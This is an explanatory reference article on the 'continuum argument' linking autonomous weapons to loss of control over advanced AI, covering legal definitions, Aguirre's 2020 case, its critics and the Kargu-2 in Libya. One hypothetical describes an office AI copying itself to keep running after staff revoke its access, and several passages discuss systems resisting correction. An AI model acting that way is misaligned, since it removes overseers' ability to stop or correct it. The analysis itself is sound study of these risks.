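# Does autonomy in today's weapons lead to loss of control over AI? The continuum argument and its critics

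## What "losing control" means in the two debates

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding at the moment of attack. Lawyers, diplomats and disarmament campaigners have argued about them since the early 2010s. Another group, mostly computer scientists and philosophers, has asked whether people could one day lose the power to correct or stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems far more capable than today's. The continuum argument holds that autonomy in weapons now and loss of control over advanced AI later are parts of one process in which people gradually hand lethal and strategic decisions to machines. People who warn of catastrophe from AI often make this argument to humanitarian campaigners who find talk of human extinction speculative.

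The continuum argument is appealing partly because both debates use the phrase "loss of human control," but the two sides usually mean control of different things.

### Weapons, targeting software and the people who use them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, explains how this works. The weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or some other signal, and it fires when the readings match a general "target profile". The user does not know in advance whom or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. Such a weapon does not need AI. The most familiar example is a landmine, whose target profile may be no more than a weight on a plate.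 The guns that warships use against incoming missiles can work the same way.

Governments have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. The *Rolling text* (2025) of their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS provisionally describes such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without human intervention. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and delegates spent much effort on the extra verb, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter on the talks by Reaching Critical Will. Each verb adds a condition, so a state could claim that a weapon falls outside the rules if a soldier has identified the target and the weapon does the rest.

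A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for people who then decide whether to attack. A car's navigation app is similar in that it proposes a turn and the driver makes it, sometimes without checking. The best-known military examples are Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* treats them as proof that the dangers of military AI have already arrived. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes such tools, so a ban based on it would not cover Gospel or Lavender. The ICRC does warn, however, that AI in targeting is eroding existing legal limits.

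Campaigners call for meaningful human control, which means that a person understands, can foresee and answers for each use of force. The wording varies (the ICRC (2019) wrote of "meaningful, effective and appropriate human control"), but the demands are fairly concrete. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* explains that the user must understand both the weapon and where it will operate, that the weapon may have to work at human speed, and that decisions made earlier in planning cannot replace control during use. The ICRC adds that a commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active. A crew on the open sea with a missile-defence gun that it can halt comes close to meeting this standard. An officer who sends an armed drone to hunt over a town for several hours does not meet it, because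 nobody could list in advance every strike the drone might make.

### Losing control of an AI system

In AI safety, loss of control means that AI systems act against what people want and people cannot correct or stop them. Suppose a company tells an office assistant program to free up storage. The program deletes the accounts archive, and when the staff revoke its password, it carries on from a copy it made of itself. Deleting the archive is an ordinary malfunction, but AI safety researchers worry about the program carrying on after the staff tried to stop it.

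No agreed definition exists beyond that core. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds that existing definitions diverge on basic points. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, requires that people have "no clear path to regaining control", while a United States Senate bill counts a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or programming. A drone that hits a school bus instead of a tank might qualify under the bill, but it would not under the Singapore wording, because the drone is gone and its owners still command their other drones. The report proposes a scale that runs from "deviation", for harm that people can contain fairly easily, through "bounded" loss of control, for great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, to "strict" loss of control,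 for outcomes as severe and permanent as human extinction. It also finds that defence documents use the phrase differently, for example for an enemy taking over an autonomous or nuclear weapon.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future. The philosophers Vold and Harris (2021) suggest in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* that the clearest example may be an asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs. They distinguish risks that could kill everyone directly from risks that could do so only through later effects. Nuclear war is mostly an indirect risk, since the explosions would not reach everyone but the ruined land and shortages afterwards might.

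In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so someone can lose control at a low level while control remains at a higher one.

The two debates involve control over four different things. Humanitarian lawyers ask whether a commander or operator controls a particular use of force. A government can lose control of the course of a conflict even though a human officer approved every strike, if each approval provokes the next faster than ministers can confer. Engineers can lose control of an AI system in a data centre with no weapon involved. The extinction warnings concern control over humanity's future, which does not belong to any one person or state, and it is hard to say who would notice its loss. The continuum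 argument has to explain how losing one of these kinds of control leads to losing another.

The choice of definition can settle whether weapons and advanced AI belong on one scale before anyone looks at a case. Chin and colleagues hold that people already lose varying degrees of control through AI far below superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Their definition puts weapons and advanced AI on the same scale almost automatically, while the Singapore definition excludes every weapon discussed so far. Neither result is much evidence about whether autonomy in weapons leads to loss of control over advanced AI.

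### Two movements and an objection

Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign against autonomous weapons, formed in October 2012 and went public the next year. It has more than 300 member organisations, and its steering committee includes Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Mines Action Canada. It works in the tradition of humanitarian disarmament, which argues for arms control on the basis of the harm weapons do to people, as with the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The coalition wants new international law that keeps the use of force under human control, and it objects to "digital dehumanisation", which means reducing people to data that machines act on. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) similarly argued to the UN in 2025 that software lacks the compassion that hard ethical choices need. The ICRC proposes prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons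 and those that target people, and restricting the rest.

The organisations that warn of catastrophic AI risk came to public attention more recently and are closer to the technology industry. They include the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and the Center for AI Safety, whose statement on extinction risk was signed by technology executives as well as academics. The two communities overlap. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute cosponsored a New York forum on an autonomous weapons treaty with the ICRC, six governments and The Elders, a group of former political leaders.

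Many people who care about the victims of present wars distrust the extinction warnings, partly because they consider them speculative. Vold and Harris, who take existential risk seriously as a field, largely concede this point. They say the events have no precedent, so the arguments for them must be theoretical and nobody can check the probabilities. They also call the best-known scenarios, such as an AI that turns the Earth's resources into paperclips, easy to dismiss as science fiction.

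Another complaint is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* makes this case for AI in general, citing wrongful arrests and housing discrimination among its examples. Jacobin's *Israel's War Crimes in Gaza Show the Real Danger of AI* (2024) argues that the pressing danger in war is people's use of AI to commit atrocities, which is already happening. The ICRC is similarly irritated, but its objection is to treating autonomous weapons themselves as speculative, and it insists that they are "not a work of science fiction".

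The complaint I'd expect to be hardest to answer concerns blame.

 

Describing the danger as machines escaping human control draws attention away from the people who built, bought and used them. WILPF warns that AI separates people from the act of violence and so raises questions about accountability. Current Affairs' *"AI Ethics" Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use* quotes a remark about Lavender: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Nobody in that account lost control of the software, and the objection is to what its users wanted and got from it.

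The media scholar Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, thinks that images of a conscious, evil superintelligence are harmful in practice, because they overstate the technology and hide the loss of meaningful human control that is already under way. She quotes a 2018 article by Stuart Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Max Tegmark and a colleague, who complained that defence officials had dismissed the risk of autonomous weapons because their experts did not believe in "the Skynet thing", the machine uprising of the *Terminator* films. The article called that risk "completely unconnected to the risk of humans using autonomous weapons as WMDs". Aguirre and Tegmark are founders of the Future of Life Institute, which has since argued that autonomous weapons are an early test for the governance of advanced AI. The two positions are compatible,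 since weapons can test governance even if their risks have a different technical cause from those of advanced AI. But the 2018 passage is awkward for anyone who argues that both risks are part of a single process.

Philosophers have examined the complaint about attention more closely than the others. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct it as a "Distraction Argument" with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and draws legislators to future systems. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. They find little evidence for either. They think ChatGPT explains the investment better than the warnings do, and they cite Californian laws on deepfakes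 and President Biden's executive order on AI as signs that politicians still attended to present harms. They also deny that the total amount of attention is fixed, though they allow that some distraction is possible.

The paper's reply answers the general complaint well but the humanitarian version less well. Its examples of present harms are deepfakes, bias, fraud and lost jobs, which are little evidence of whether governments neglect people killed with the help of targeting software. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, the month the paper appeared. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote it, works at the Future of Life Institute. Researchers have run surveys on whether warnings of extinction lower the public's concern for present harms, but no finding about attention bears on the complaint about blame.

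### Four versions of the continuum argument

People who reply to these critics with the continuum argument tend to conflate several claims. This reference separates four of them, using its own labels, because evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The shared-failure claim is that the same defects that make autonomous weapons unsafe would make advanced AI uncontrollable. In the ICRC's example, the clearest from the weapons side, a weapon that uses machine learning may change how it functions after activation, so that its user can no longer understand or predict it. AI safety researchers worry about the same opacity. Another resemblance is that a weapon's target profile specifies what the commander wants hit but will never capture all of it. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate this problem for AI with King Midas, who got the gold he asked for but could not eat.

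The resemblance has limits, though. Mines do not learn, and according to Current Affairs the techniques behind Lavender are much older than ChatGPT's and nothing like them. The fear about advanced AI also draws on what Vold and Harris set out as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that almost any intelligent system is likely to adopt certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, whatever its final goal. Such a system might resist correction, which is different from a drone mistaking a tractor for a tank.

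The pathway claim is that giving AI military authority gives a future uncontrolled system the means to do great harm. Suppose an air force connects an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human direction, to its missile launchers. Some years later, a far more capable model replaces it and inherits the connection. More generally, Stix and colleagues advise governments to look at where a system works, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, and they list the military among the high-stakes settings. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause loss of control once something goes wrong. The trigger could as easily be an ordinary malfunction as a system with aims of its own.

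Some sceptics argue that people can always refuse to give a superintelligence weapons. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that this would work, because a system that plans and persuades better than people do would probably find its own way to get what it needs. If they are right, withholding launch authority offers little protection against a superintelligence. The pathway claim is then strongest for systems of middling ability, which could do great harm with the access people gave them but could not have obtained it alone.

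The competition claim is that rivalry makes each transfer of authority to machines hard to refuse and hard to reverse. If one navy lets its interceptors fire without approval, a rival whose officers still confirm each shot may decide that the delay is too risky. Vold and Harris report the same logic among AI developers, where a leading team that pauses to install safety controls may lose its lead to a competitor that does not. A state may also feel pressure to strike early merely because it believes its enemy can find its nuclear submarines. This is probably the easiest of the four claims to believe and the least specific to AI, since nuclear rivals faced much the same pressure.

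The precedent claim is that rules on autonomous weapons would make rules on advanced AI easier to reach. It depends on diplomacy and doesn't require autonomous weapons and advanced AI to be technically similar. The ICRC cites the prohibition on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before such weapons had spread, as a model for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The precedent claim treats that treaty, in turn, as a model for rules on advanced AI. This is a big extension, because a blinding laser has a single military use, whereas AI, as Vold and Harris point out, is a general-purpose technology with many kinds of user.

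Vold and Harris treat the control problem, the AI race and the weaponisation of AI as three separate reasons for concern, which they class under accident, the structure of competition and misuse respectively. They conclude that autonomous weapons pose an existential risk only indirectly, if at all, for instance by making wars easier to start. They also consider Geoffrey Hinton's scenario in which killer drones somehow learn to act independently of their controllers and destroy humanity. They find that "somehow" could mean a hacker, a malfunction or the familiar control problem, none of which is peculiar to drones. They do see connections between the three concerns. A race can lead developers to do too little of the safety work that the control problem demands, and the more weaponry an automated system controls, the more harm its malfunction can do. These connections give modest support to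 the competition and pathway claims, though Vold and Harris see no need to merge the subjects.

Whether the links are any stronger than that depends on particular cases. For each case, the questions are which of the four claims it supports and whether a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have changed the outcome. That ban is the measure on which the humanitarian campaign and the ICRC come closest to agreeing.

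## The Future of Life Institute's case for autonomous weapons as an early test

The Future of Life Institute set out the precedent claim in full in 2020. By then it had opposed autonomous weapons for five years, mainly because it expected people to misuse them, and most of its reasons for wanting a treaty were unrelated to advanced AI.

### From an open letter to a film about drones

On 28 July 2015 researchers issued an open letter on autonomous weapons at the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence. The copy published by Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives 20,171 signatories, 2,981 of them AI and robotics researchers. They included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell (2022) recalls that Human Rights Watch had asked him to support its campaign two years before the letter.

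The signatories argued that if one major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no costly raw materials, so every significant power could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They expected terrorists, dictators and warlords to get hold of these weapons and use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group. The letter's signatories also wrote that most chemists have no interest in building chemical weapons, and that most AI researchers likewise did not want colleagues to turn the public against the field by building AI weapons. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

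Nowhere did they mention machines escaping control. In every misuse they described, the weapon does what its owner wants.

The Kalashnikov was an awkward comparison because it conveys that autonomous weapons could be cheap, but not that they could do more damage without more soldiers, which came to worry the institute most. As the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) explains, a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, whereas the owner of autonomous weapons can do more damage simply by having more of them. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh, in *Why we really should ban autonomous weapons*, likewise warned of cheap micro-robots that could kill thousands of people anonymously.

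In 2017 the institute and Russell turned this idea into a short film, *Slaughterbots*. As Weber describes it, a chief executive shows off swarms of small drones that recognise faces and carry explosives. He promises that a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city, "the bad half". Swarms then attack members of parliament and hundreds of politically active students. Viewers clicked on the film more than two million times within a few days.

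Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the film "very much science fiction" in an op-ed excerpted by CNAS (2017) and said that as an argument for a ban it "fails miserably". Russell had already told an interviewer, Crowder (2017), that the technology was essentially feasible, because a slaughterbot needs to be only 90% reliable, or even 50%. The danger he described doesn't depend on the shared-failure claim, since someone who wants to kill a crowd can make up for a 50% failure rate by sending twice as many weapons.

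Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and their colleague Conn answered Scharre in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces their main claim, that weapons needing no individual supervision are potentially "scalable weapons of mass destruction" because a few people can launch any number of them. They called this an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". Their remark about Skynet also comes from the *Spectrum* article.

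### Aguirre's post of November 2020

The comparison between autonomous weapons and advanced AI was prominent in the institute's position by June 2020, when Jones (2020), in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, called the weapons "an early test" for avoiding an AI arms race. Aguirre made the argument at length in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He posted it on 11 November on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who study AI risk, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time.

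Aguirre wrote the post because he and the institute had the strong impression that many effective altruists doubted whether autonomous weapons mattered. He wanted people who already took extinction seriously to care about them too. Most people who use the continuum argument today are instead trying to get humanitarian campaigners to take extinction seriously. Aguirre's argument doesn't help with that, because a campaigner who wants a treaty for its own sake gains no reason to worry about advanced AI from hearing that the treaty would also be good practice for governing it.

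Aguirre gives three reasons for working on the issue. One is that governing autonomous weapons is a dry run and a precedent for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Another is that some of these weapons could kill on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. The last is that autonomous weapons make war, including nuclear war, more likely.

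Aguirre repeats the 2018 argument about mass killing and adds cost estimates. He defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person directly kill many people with very little supporting organisation. He supposes a factory could make armed microdrones for $100 each. If half of them fail, each death takes two drones, or $200, and he doubles that to cover delivery. At $400 per death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million, and the drones might fit in one shipping container. He estimates that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people, but a warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions spent on development. The drones could also pick out people by uniform, language or ethnic group and would leave buildings standing. He thinks this makes their use more likely, since an attacker could tell himself that he was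 killing only the right people.

A sceptic who had written at length on the subject replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that microdrones at that price fly about 100 metres, while drones with a range of several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm would need half an hour to spread 10 kilometres from its container. The first explosions would warn everyone else, and most people would be indoors or in vehicles. The sceptic added that three years after the film, nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones. Aguirre answered that this assumed that attackers would make limited progress while every vulnerable site had defences, and he cited the Turkish Kargu drone as evidence that lethal autonomous weapons were fairly easy to build. He agreed that small states were a greater worry than terrorist groups. The two disagree about batteries, prices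 and defences, and neither position depends on a view about AGI.

### Seven parallels and the "Skynet" sentence

The link to AGI rests on seven parallels. The right-hand column sorts them by the four claims in the previous section. This classification is not Aguirre's.

| Parallel between autonomous weapons and AGI | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|
| Rivals naturally fall into a dangerous race | Competition |
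| Armed forces may take part in AGI and certainly will in weapons | Pathway, weakly |
| National governments will probably take part in AGI and certainly will in weapons | Precedent |
| Secrecy and hazardous information are likely | Precedent, as an obstacle |
| Ethical questions about responsibility arise, perhaps more openly with weapons | None of the four |
| Unpredictability and loss of control are key issues | Shared failure |
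| Early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, later ones because they are competent | Shared failure |

Most of these resemblances concern politics, and the last is as much a difference as a resemblance. Better engineering makes a drone safer if the danger is that it mistakes a farmer for a soldier, but ordinary engineering improvements make a system more dangerous if the danger is that it is very good at pursuing a goal its owners did not intend.

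Aguirre draws a closer technical link between autonomous weapons and loss of control, using a dilemma about illegal orders. Suppose a commander tells an autonomous weapon to do something illegal. If its makers let it refuse, they have built a weapon that does not always accept correction, which is what AI safety researchers fear. If they make it always obey, they remove an old safeguard against atrocity, the soldier who might have refused. Humanitarian lawyers and AI safety researchers both have reason to care about this case, but they would probably want the machine to do opposite things.

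He also thinks it may be much easier to build a weapon that kills effectively than one that can obey the law of war, which might require AGI. He calls letting a machine decide to kill "a deep moral error", yet says such concerns are "not foremost from the perspective of overall expected utility". Stop Killer Robots puts dehumanisation near the centre of its case, so it and the Future of Life Institute can support the same treaty while disagreeing about what is most wrong with the weapons.

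This case may not fit with what Aguirre signed in 2018. The sentence Weber quotes does not stop at mass killing. In it, Aguirre and his three co-authors called the Skynet risk "completely unconnected" to mass killing "or to any of the other risks". Two years later, Aguirre listed loss of control as a key issue for both weapons and AGI, and wrote that the behaviour of many interacting autonomous weapons "corresponds closely to the control problem in AI in general".

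Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the 2018 sentence is read as a reply to officials who had reasoned that autonomous weapons are nothing to fear because machines will not rise up. That inference is bad whatever one thinks about AGI, so one can reject it and still believe that AGI is dangerous. Russell had co-written MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which defended the philosopher Nick Bostrom against a survey that purported to show that few experts shared his fears. The precedent claim is also unaffected, since it never depended on a technical resemblance.

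The shared-failure claim is harder to defend. If the same defect makes a drone unpredictable and an AGI uncontrollable, then "completely unconnected" was too strong. The best reply is probably that loss of control over a weapon means only that its user cannot foresee or stop what it does. Weber similarly says that layers of software may have unpredictable effects, but that the drones in the film cannot develop goals of their own. This reply makes the 2018 sentence defensible, but it removes most of the resemblance between the two problems, since the fear about AGI is largely about systems whose goals lead them to resist correction. It is hard to see how Aguirre can hold both the 2018 sentence and a strong version of the shared-failure claim.

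### A treaty as practice

Aguirre argues that limiting autonomous weapons would set a precedent for governing AGI, which would take cooperation between hostile states and their armed forces. The habits and institutions for this would take time to build. Bodies that already work on AI, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they get no practice in the disputes about national power that would dominate the worst kind of race to AGI. Negotiating limits on autonomous weapons would supply that practice. Aguirre calls this the easiest available "win" because the weapons are unpopular, few companies yet profit from them, and AI researchers overwhelmingly oppose an arms race in them. Success would show rivals that each of them gains from restraint, and it would set a first agreed limit on what people may delegate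 to AI.

As evidence of researchers' views, he cites a poll on the Asilomar Principles, an early set of principles for AI, in which the principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons received the most support. For public opinion, he cites a European poll in which 73% favoured a treaty, and he notes that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned it. A footnote on another survey from the same sponsor gives 61% "pro" and 22% "con" for the use of the weapons. Those figures would contradict the point they are meant to support, so he presumably switched them.

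Jones had gone further in June, writing that if states cannot prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons, it is "nearly impossible to see" how they could avoid a reckless race to AGI. Jones also had a moral precedent in mind. Once the world accepts that software may decide to kill, people will find it harder to insist that a human answer for what software decides in a court or a hospital. Humanitarian campaigners would probably find this moral version the most congenial, because it starts from responsibility and doesn't depend on superintelligence. The institute kept circulating the wider claim afterwards. Its podcast episode *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) includes the governance of autonomous weapons as "norm setting for global AI issues" among its topics.

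The sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what the world had learned from the Ottawa Treaty that would help with AGI, and answered, "I don't know. Maybe." The treaty bans anti-personnel landmines, and so already prohibits one simple kind of autonomous weapon. Aguirre thought landmines were the wrong analogy and preferred the Biological Weapons Convention, from which he believed people had learned something about governing dangerous technology, though he did not say what. Jones had also cited that convention, as a treaty that did good without any clear means of enforcement. That lack of enforcement may make it a poor model for AGI. A state that agreed to hold back its most capable AI would want to check that its rivals were doing the same, and a treaty without inspections gives diplomats no experience of arranging such checks.

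A further difficulty is that the test case is an easy one. Aguirre recommends starting with weapons like slaughterbots, which have great potential for abuse and "relatively little real military advantage to major powers". AGI would presumably offer an enormous military advantage, and rich companies already have a stake in it. When the sceptic suggested that agreements on civilian AI or supercomputing would be easier still, Aguirre replied that an agreement on something unimportant proves little, and that the point was to succeed where armed forces care. By that standard, a ban on weapons that the major powers hardly want proves less than he hopes. The sceptic also predicted that diplomacy over AI weapons would stop being easy as the weapons became more useful in battle.

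The purpose of the precedent depends on what people want for AGI. The sceptic wanted states to lay the groundwork for developing it safely, so saw a complete ban on autonomous weapons as the wrong lesson and a lost chance to practise building such systems well. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone was calling for a complete ban, and that defensive and non-lethal systems would leave plenty to practise on. Someone who thinks no state should build AGI could welcome a complete ban for the same reason the sceptic disliked it.

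On LessWrong, a commenter whom Aguirre calls Ben doubted that a weapons treaty would help with either problem. He put the chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come out of work on science, engineering or profitable services at more than 30%, in which case treaties about warfare might be the wrong tool. He also feared that a treaty would use up the goodwill needed later for rules on AGI. Aguirre saw no reason to think that goodwill comes in a fixed amount, since one agreement often creates the machinery for the next, but he said that a treaty on powerful AI would clearly matter more if he had to choose. He also conceded that if AGI came mainly from private companies, with armed forces in a secondary role, the work on weapons would be "less relevant and precedent-setting". This concession matters more now that private companies have built the leading AI systems, though it would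 matter somewhat less if governments took over those systems or came to depend on them in war.

The commenters who worked on technical safety were even less enthusiastic. One found the post persuasive but could not name any research topic to which autonomous weapons were more relevant than other AI. Aguirre suggested the conflict between making a weapon predictable to its user and making it hard for an enemy to exploit. Another reader replied that this question was irrelevant to AGI, because a designer who has to fight their own system has already lost.

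### Soldiers' lives against nuclear risk

The 2015 signatories had noted that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the owner's casualties but makes it easier to go to war. Aguirre puts numbers on that exchange. Suppose that N soldiers would die in a war fought by people, and that with probability Pn this war, or a related one, turns nuclear and kills M people. The expected number of deaths is N + Pn × M. Now let machines replace all the soldiers, so that none of the N die, and let the probability of nuclear war rise to Py. The expected number of deaths becomes Py × M. Subtracting the first total from the second gives the change that autonomy brings:

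(Py − Pn) × M − N

The post gives the formula as (Py − Pn)(M − N), which does not follow from its own terms. Because M is larger than N, this version is positive whenever Py exceeds Pn, so autonomy could never save lives on balance if it raised the risk at all. In the corrected version, autonomy causes a net loss of life only when the rise in probability, Py − Pn, is greater than N/M.

The break-even increase in the probability of nuclear war is very low, however. Aguirre puts N at tens of thousands at most and M at between one and seven billion. With N at 50,000 and M at 4 billion, N/M is one in 80,000. If autonomy raised the probability of nuclear war by one in a million, it would add 4,000 expected deaths and spare 50,000 soldiers, a gain that the printed formula would count as a loss. If it raised the probability by one percentage point, it would add 40 million expected deaths, and sparing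 50,000 soldiers would barely offset them. The error in the formula therefore does little to weaken his conclusion, provided that autonomy raises the probability.

The result depends almost entirely on that condition. If autonomy lowered the probability of nuclear war by one in 80,000, the benefit would equal another 50,000 lives saved, and a slightly larger reduction would outweigh the lives of all the soldiers combined. The formula is so sensitive to nuclear risk that its result mostly depends on whether one already thinks the weapons make nuclear war more or less likely, and nobody can measure a change of one in 80,000 in the chance of something that has never happened.

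Aguirre expects autonomous weapons to lower the threshold for violence between states, to react to one another too fast for people to step in, and to become harder to predict as each side tries to outwit the other. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, later argued similarly that replacing soldiers with machines puts fewer soldiers at risk and so makes war politically easier. They add that this worry has had less attention than superintelligent AGI, although it needs fewer assumptions. The sceptic thought that an incident is less likely to escalate if few people die at its start, and that a lower threshold for conflict does not necessarily mean more deaths overall. Both views are plausible and neither comes with data, though Aguirre cites a RAND study and a dissertation by Scharre, the critic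 of the film, who concluded that widespread use of fully autonomous weapons would probably undermine stability.

The sceptic also tried to raise the estimate of lives saved. Some 87,000 people were dying each year in conflicts involving states. If automation cut that by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. That is 13 times the 50,000 in the example above, so the break-even rise in nuclear risk is also 13 times larger, at about 0.016 percentage points. Aguirre had suggested a 10% relative increase in nuclear risk, which current estimates put at between 0.5% and 20% over the next few decades. That increase would mean between 500,000 and 150 million expected deaths. The sceptic took 10% as a middling estimate of the risk, which gives 40 million deaths, and accepted that this outweighs the lives saved, but considered a 10% increase too pessimistic. On these numbers,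 the sceptic's case fails if autonomy moves the risk from 10% to 10.02%, so the sceptic has to argue that autonomy has practically no effect on nuclear risk or reduces it.

Even if Aguirre is right about the direction, a treaty might not bring the probability back down to Pn. He concedes in a footnote that, at least for the United States, small drones flown by people would probably lower the threshold for using force much as autonomous ones would. His argument about machines reacting to machines does depend on autonomy.

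### What the treaty would leave out

Aguirre sorts autonomous weapons by whether they target people, crewed vehicles and installations, or other autonomous weapons. He wants states to prohibit well-defined classes, starting with slaughterbots, generally allow automated defences against missiles and other uncrewed objects, and negotiate over the rest. Agreements on tracking, proliferation and human control would cover whatever remained legal. Prohibiting weapons that target people would directly address his concern about mass killing. It would do much less about escalation, because the duels he fears most are between machines, and those weapons would at best come under the looser rules.

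Several readers on LessWrong doubted that anyone could write workable rules. Ben thought that requiring a human in the loop would be too weak, since an official could press "confirm" without understanding the basis for the system's decision. He wanted to see a workable proposal before a campaign. Another commenter observed that universities, farm-drone makers and Amazon were all developing the same navigation software as arms companies, so a ban would leave little technical barrier between the legal product and the weapon. Aguirre replied that amateurs will not build drones that kill on a mass scale, and that an open arms race between major powers is a far greater danger than whatever amateurs do build.

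The broadest objection came from a commenter named Oliver, who believed that most regulation does more harm than good and that the institute had not done the work to show that this treaty would be an exception. He argued that laws between parties who distrust one another have to be simple and hard to evade, and that some problems do not allow such laws. He thought this counted against the early-test idea because people who push through a bad rule on weapons will have less credibility when they ask for one on AGI. Aguirre replied that armed forces will adopt some policy on these weapons in any case, and that the fair comparison was with arms control, such as the conventions on biological weapons and outer space. Oliver answered that lawyers he had consulted found the space treaty hopelessly ambiguous. His point about credibility is good and does not depend on his low opinion of regulation.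 A weak treaty that states sign and then ignore might also teach them that accepting rules on AI commits them to little.

Aguirre also narrows the subject at the outset. He sets aside cyberweapons, including those that use AI, as a separate issue, along with military AI that assists people and is not directly related to the use of force, "from strategy to target identification". Jones had similarly counted support for human decisions, and more accurate identification of legitimate targets, among the acceptable and beneficial uses of military AI. These choices keep the proposed treaty manageable, and they may have seemed harmless in 2020. Like the ICRC's definition, they leave out Gospel and Lavender. They also leave out AI agents that break into computer networks and models that advise governments on whether to escalate. If authority passes to machines step by step, as the continuum argument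 holds, much of it will probably pass through software of this kind, which the proposed prohibition would not cover.

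## Autonomous targeting in Libya, Ukraine and Iran

Turkish Kargu drones may have already hunted soldiers in Libya when Aguirre cited the Kargu in November 2020, according to a UN panel report published the following March. Since then, software has taken over more of each attack from drone pilots in the Russia–Ukraine war, and in February 2026 American missiles hit a school in Iran after planners used software to help prepare targets. Reporting on the treaty campaign, such as an article by Common Dreams, now discusses the deaths in Ukraine and Iran together. But the machines did very different jobs in these cases, and people still dispute how much the machine decided in each.

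### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020 forces of Libya's UN-backed government, which Turkey supported, drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that uncrewed aircraft and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers (reprinted in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability. KPBS (2021) explains this as a weapon's ability to guide itself after someone fires it.

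The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter, essentially a consumer drone that dives into its target. A pilot can fly it by hand, choosing the target and watching the drone hit it. It can also steer itself by machine vision, using software that recognises objects in camera images. An operator would then send it towards an area, where it would dive at an object that matched one of the kinds the software has learned. If the software mistakes a farm truck for an army truck, or if the army truck is full of wounded men, an operator without a data link cannot call the drone off.

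Nobody has established which of these happened. The panel's sentence about data links describes what the programming allowed, not how anyone used it, and the words "remotely engaged" suggest a human operator. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute at the United States Military Academy at West Point, refers only to "a possible use". The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone can strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

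The number of people killed by autonomous weapons in Libya is just as uncertain, and it could be zero. The panel wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" while harassed by both uncrewed aircraft and autonomous weapons, so no particular death can be attributed to Kargu. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) took the panel to imply that the drones probably killed people, but the Lieber Institute noted that the panel did not say so for certain.

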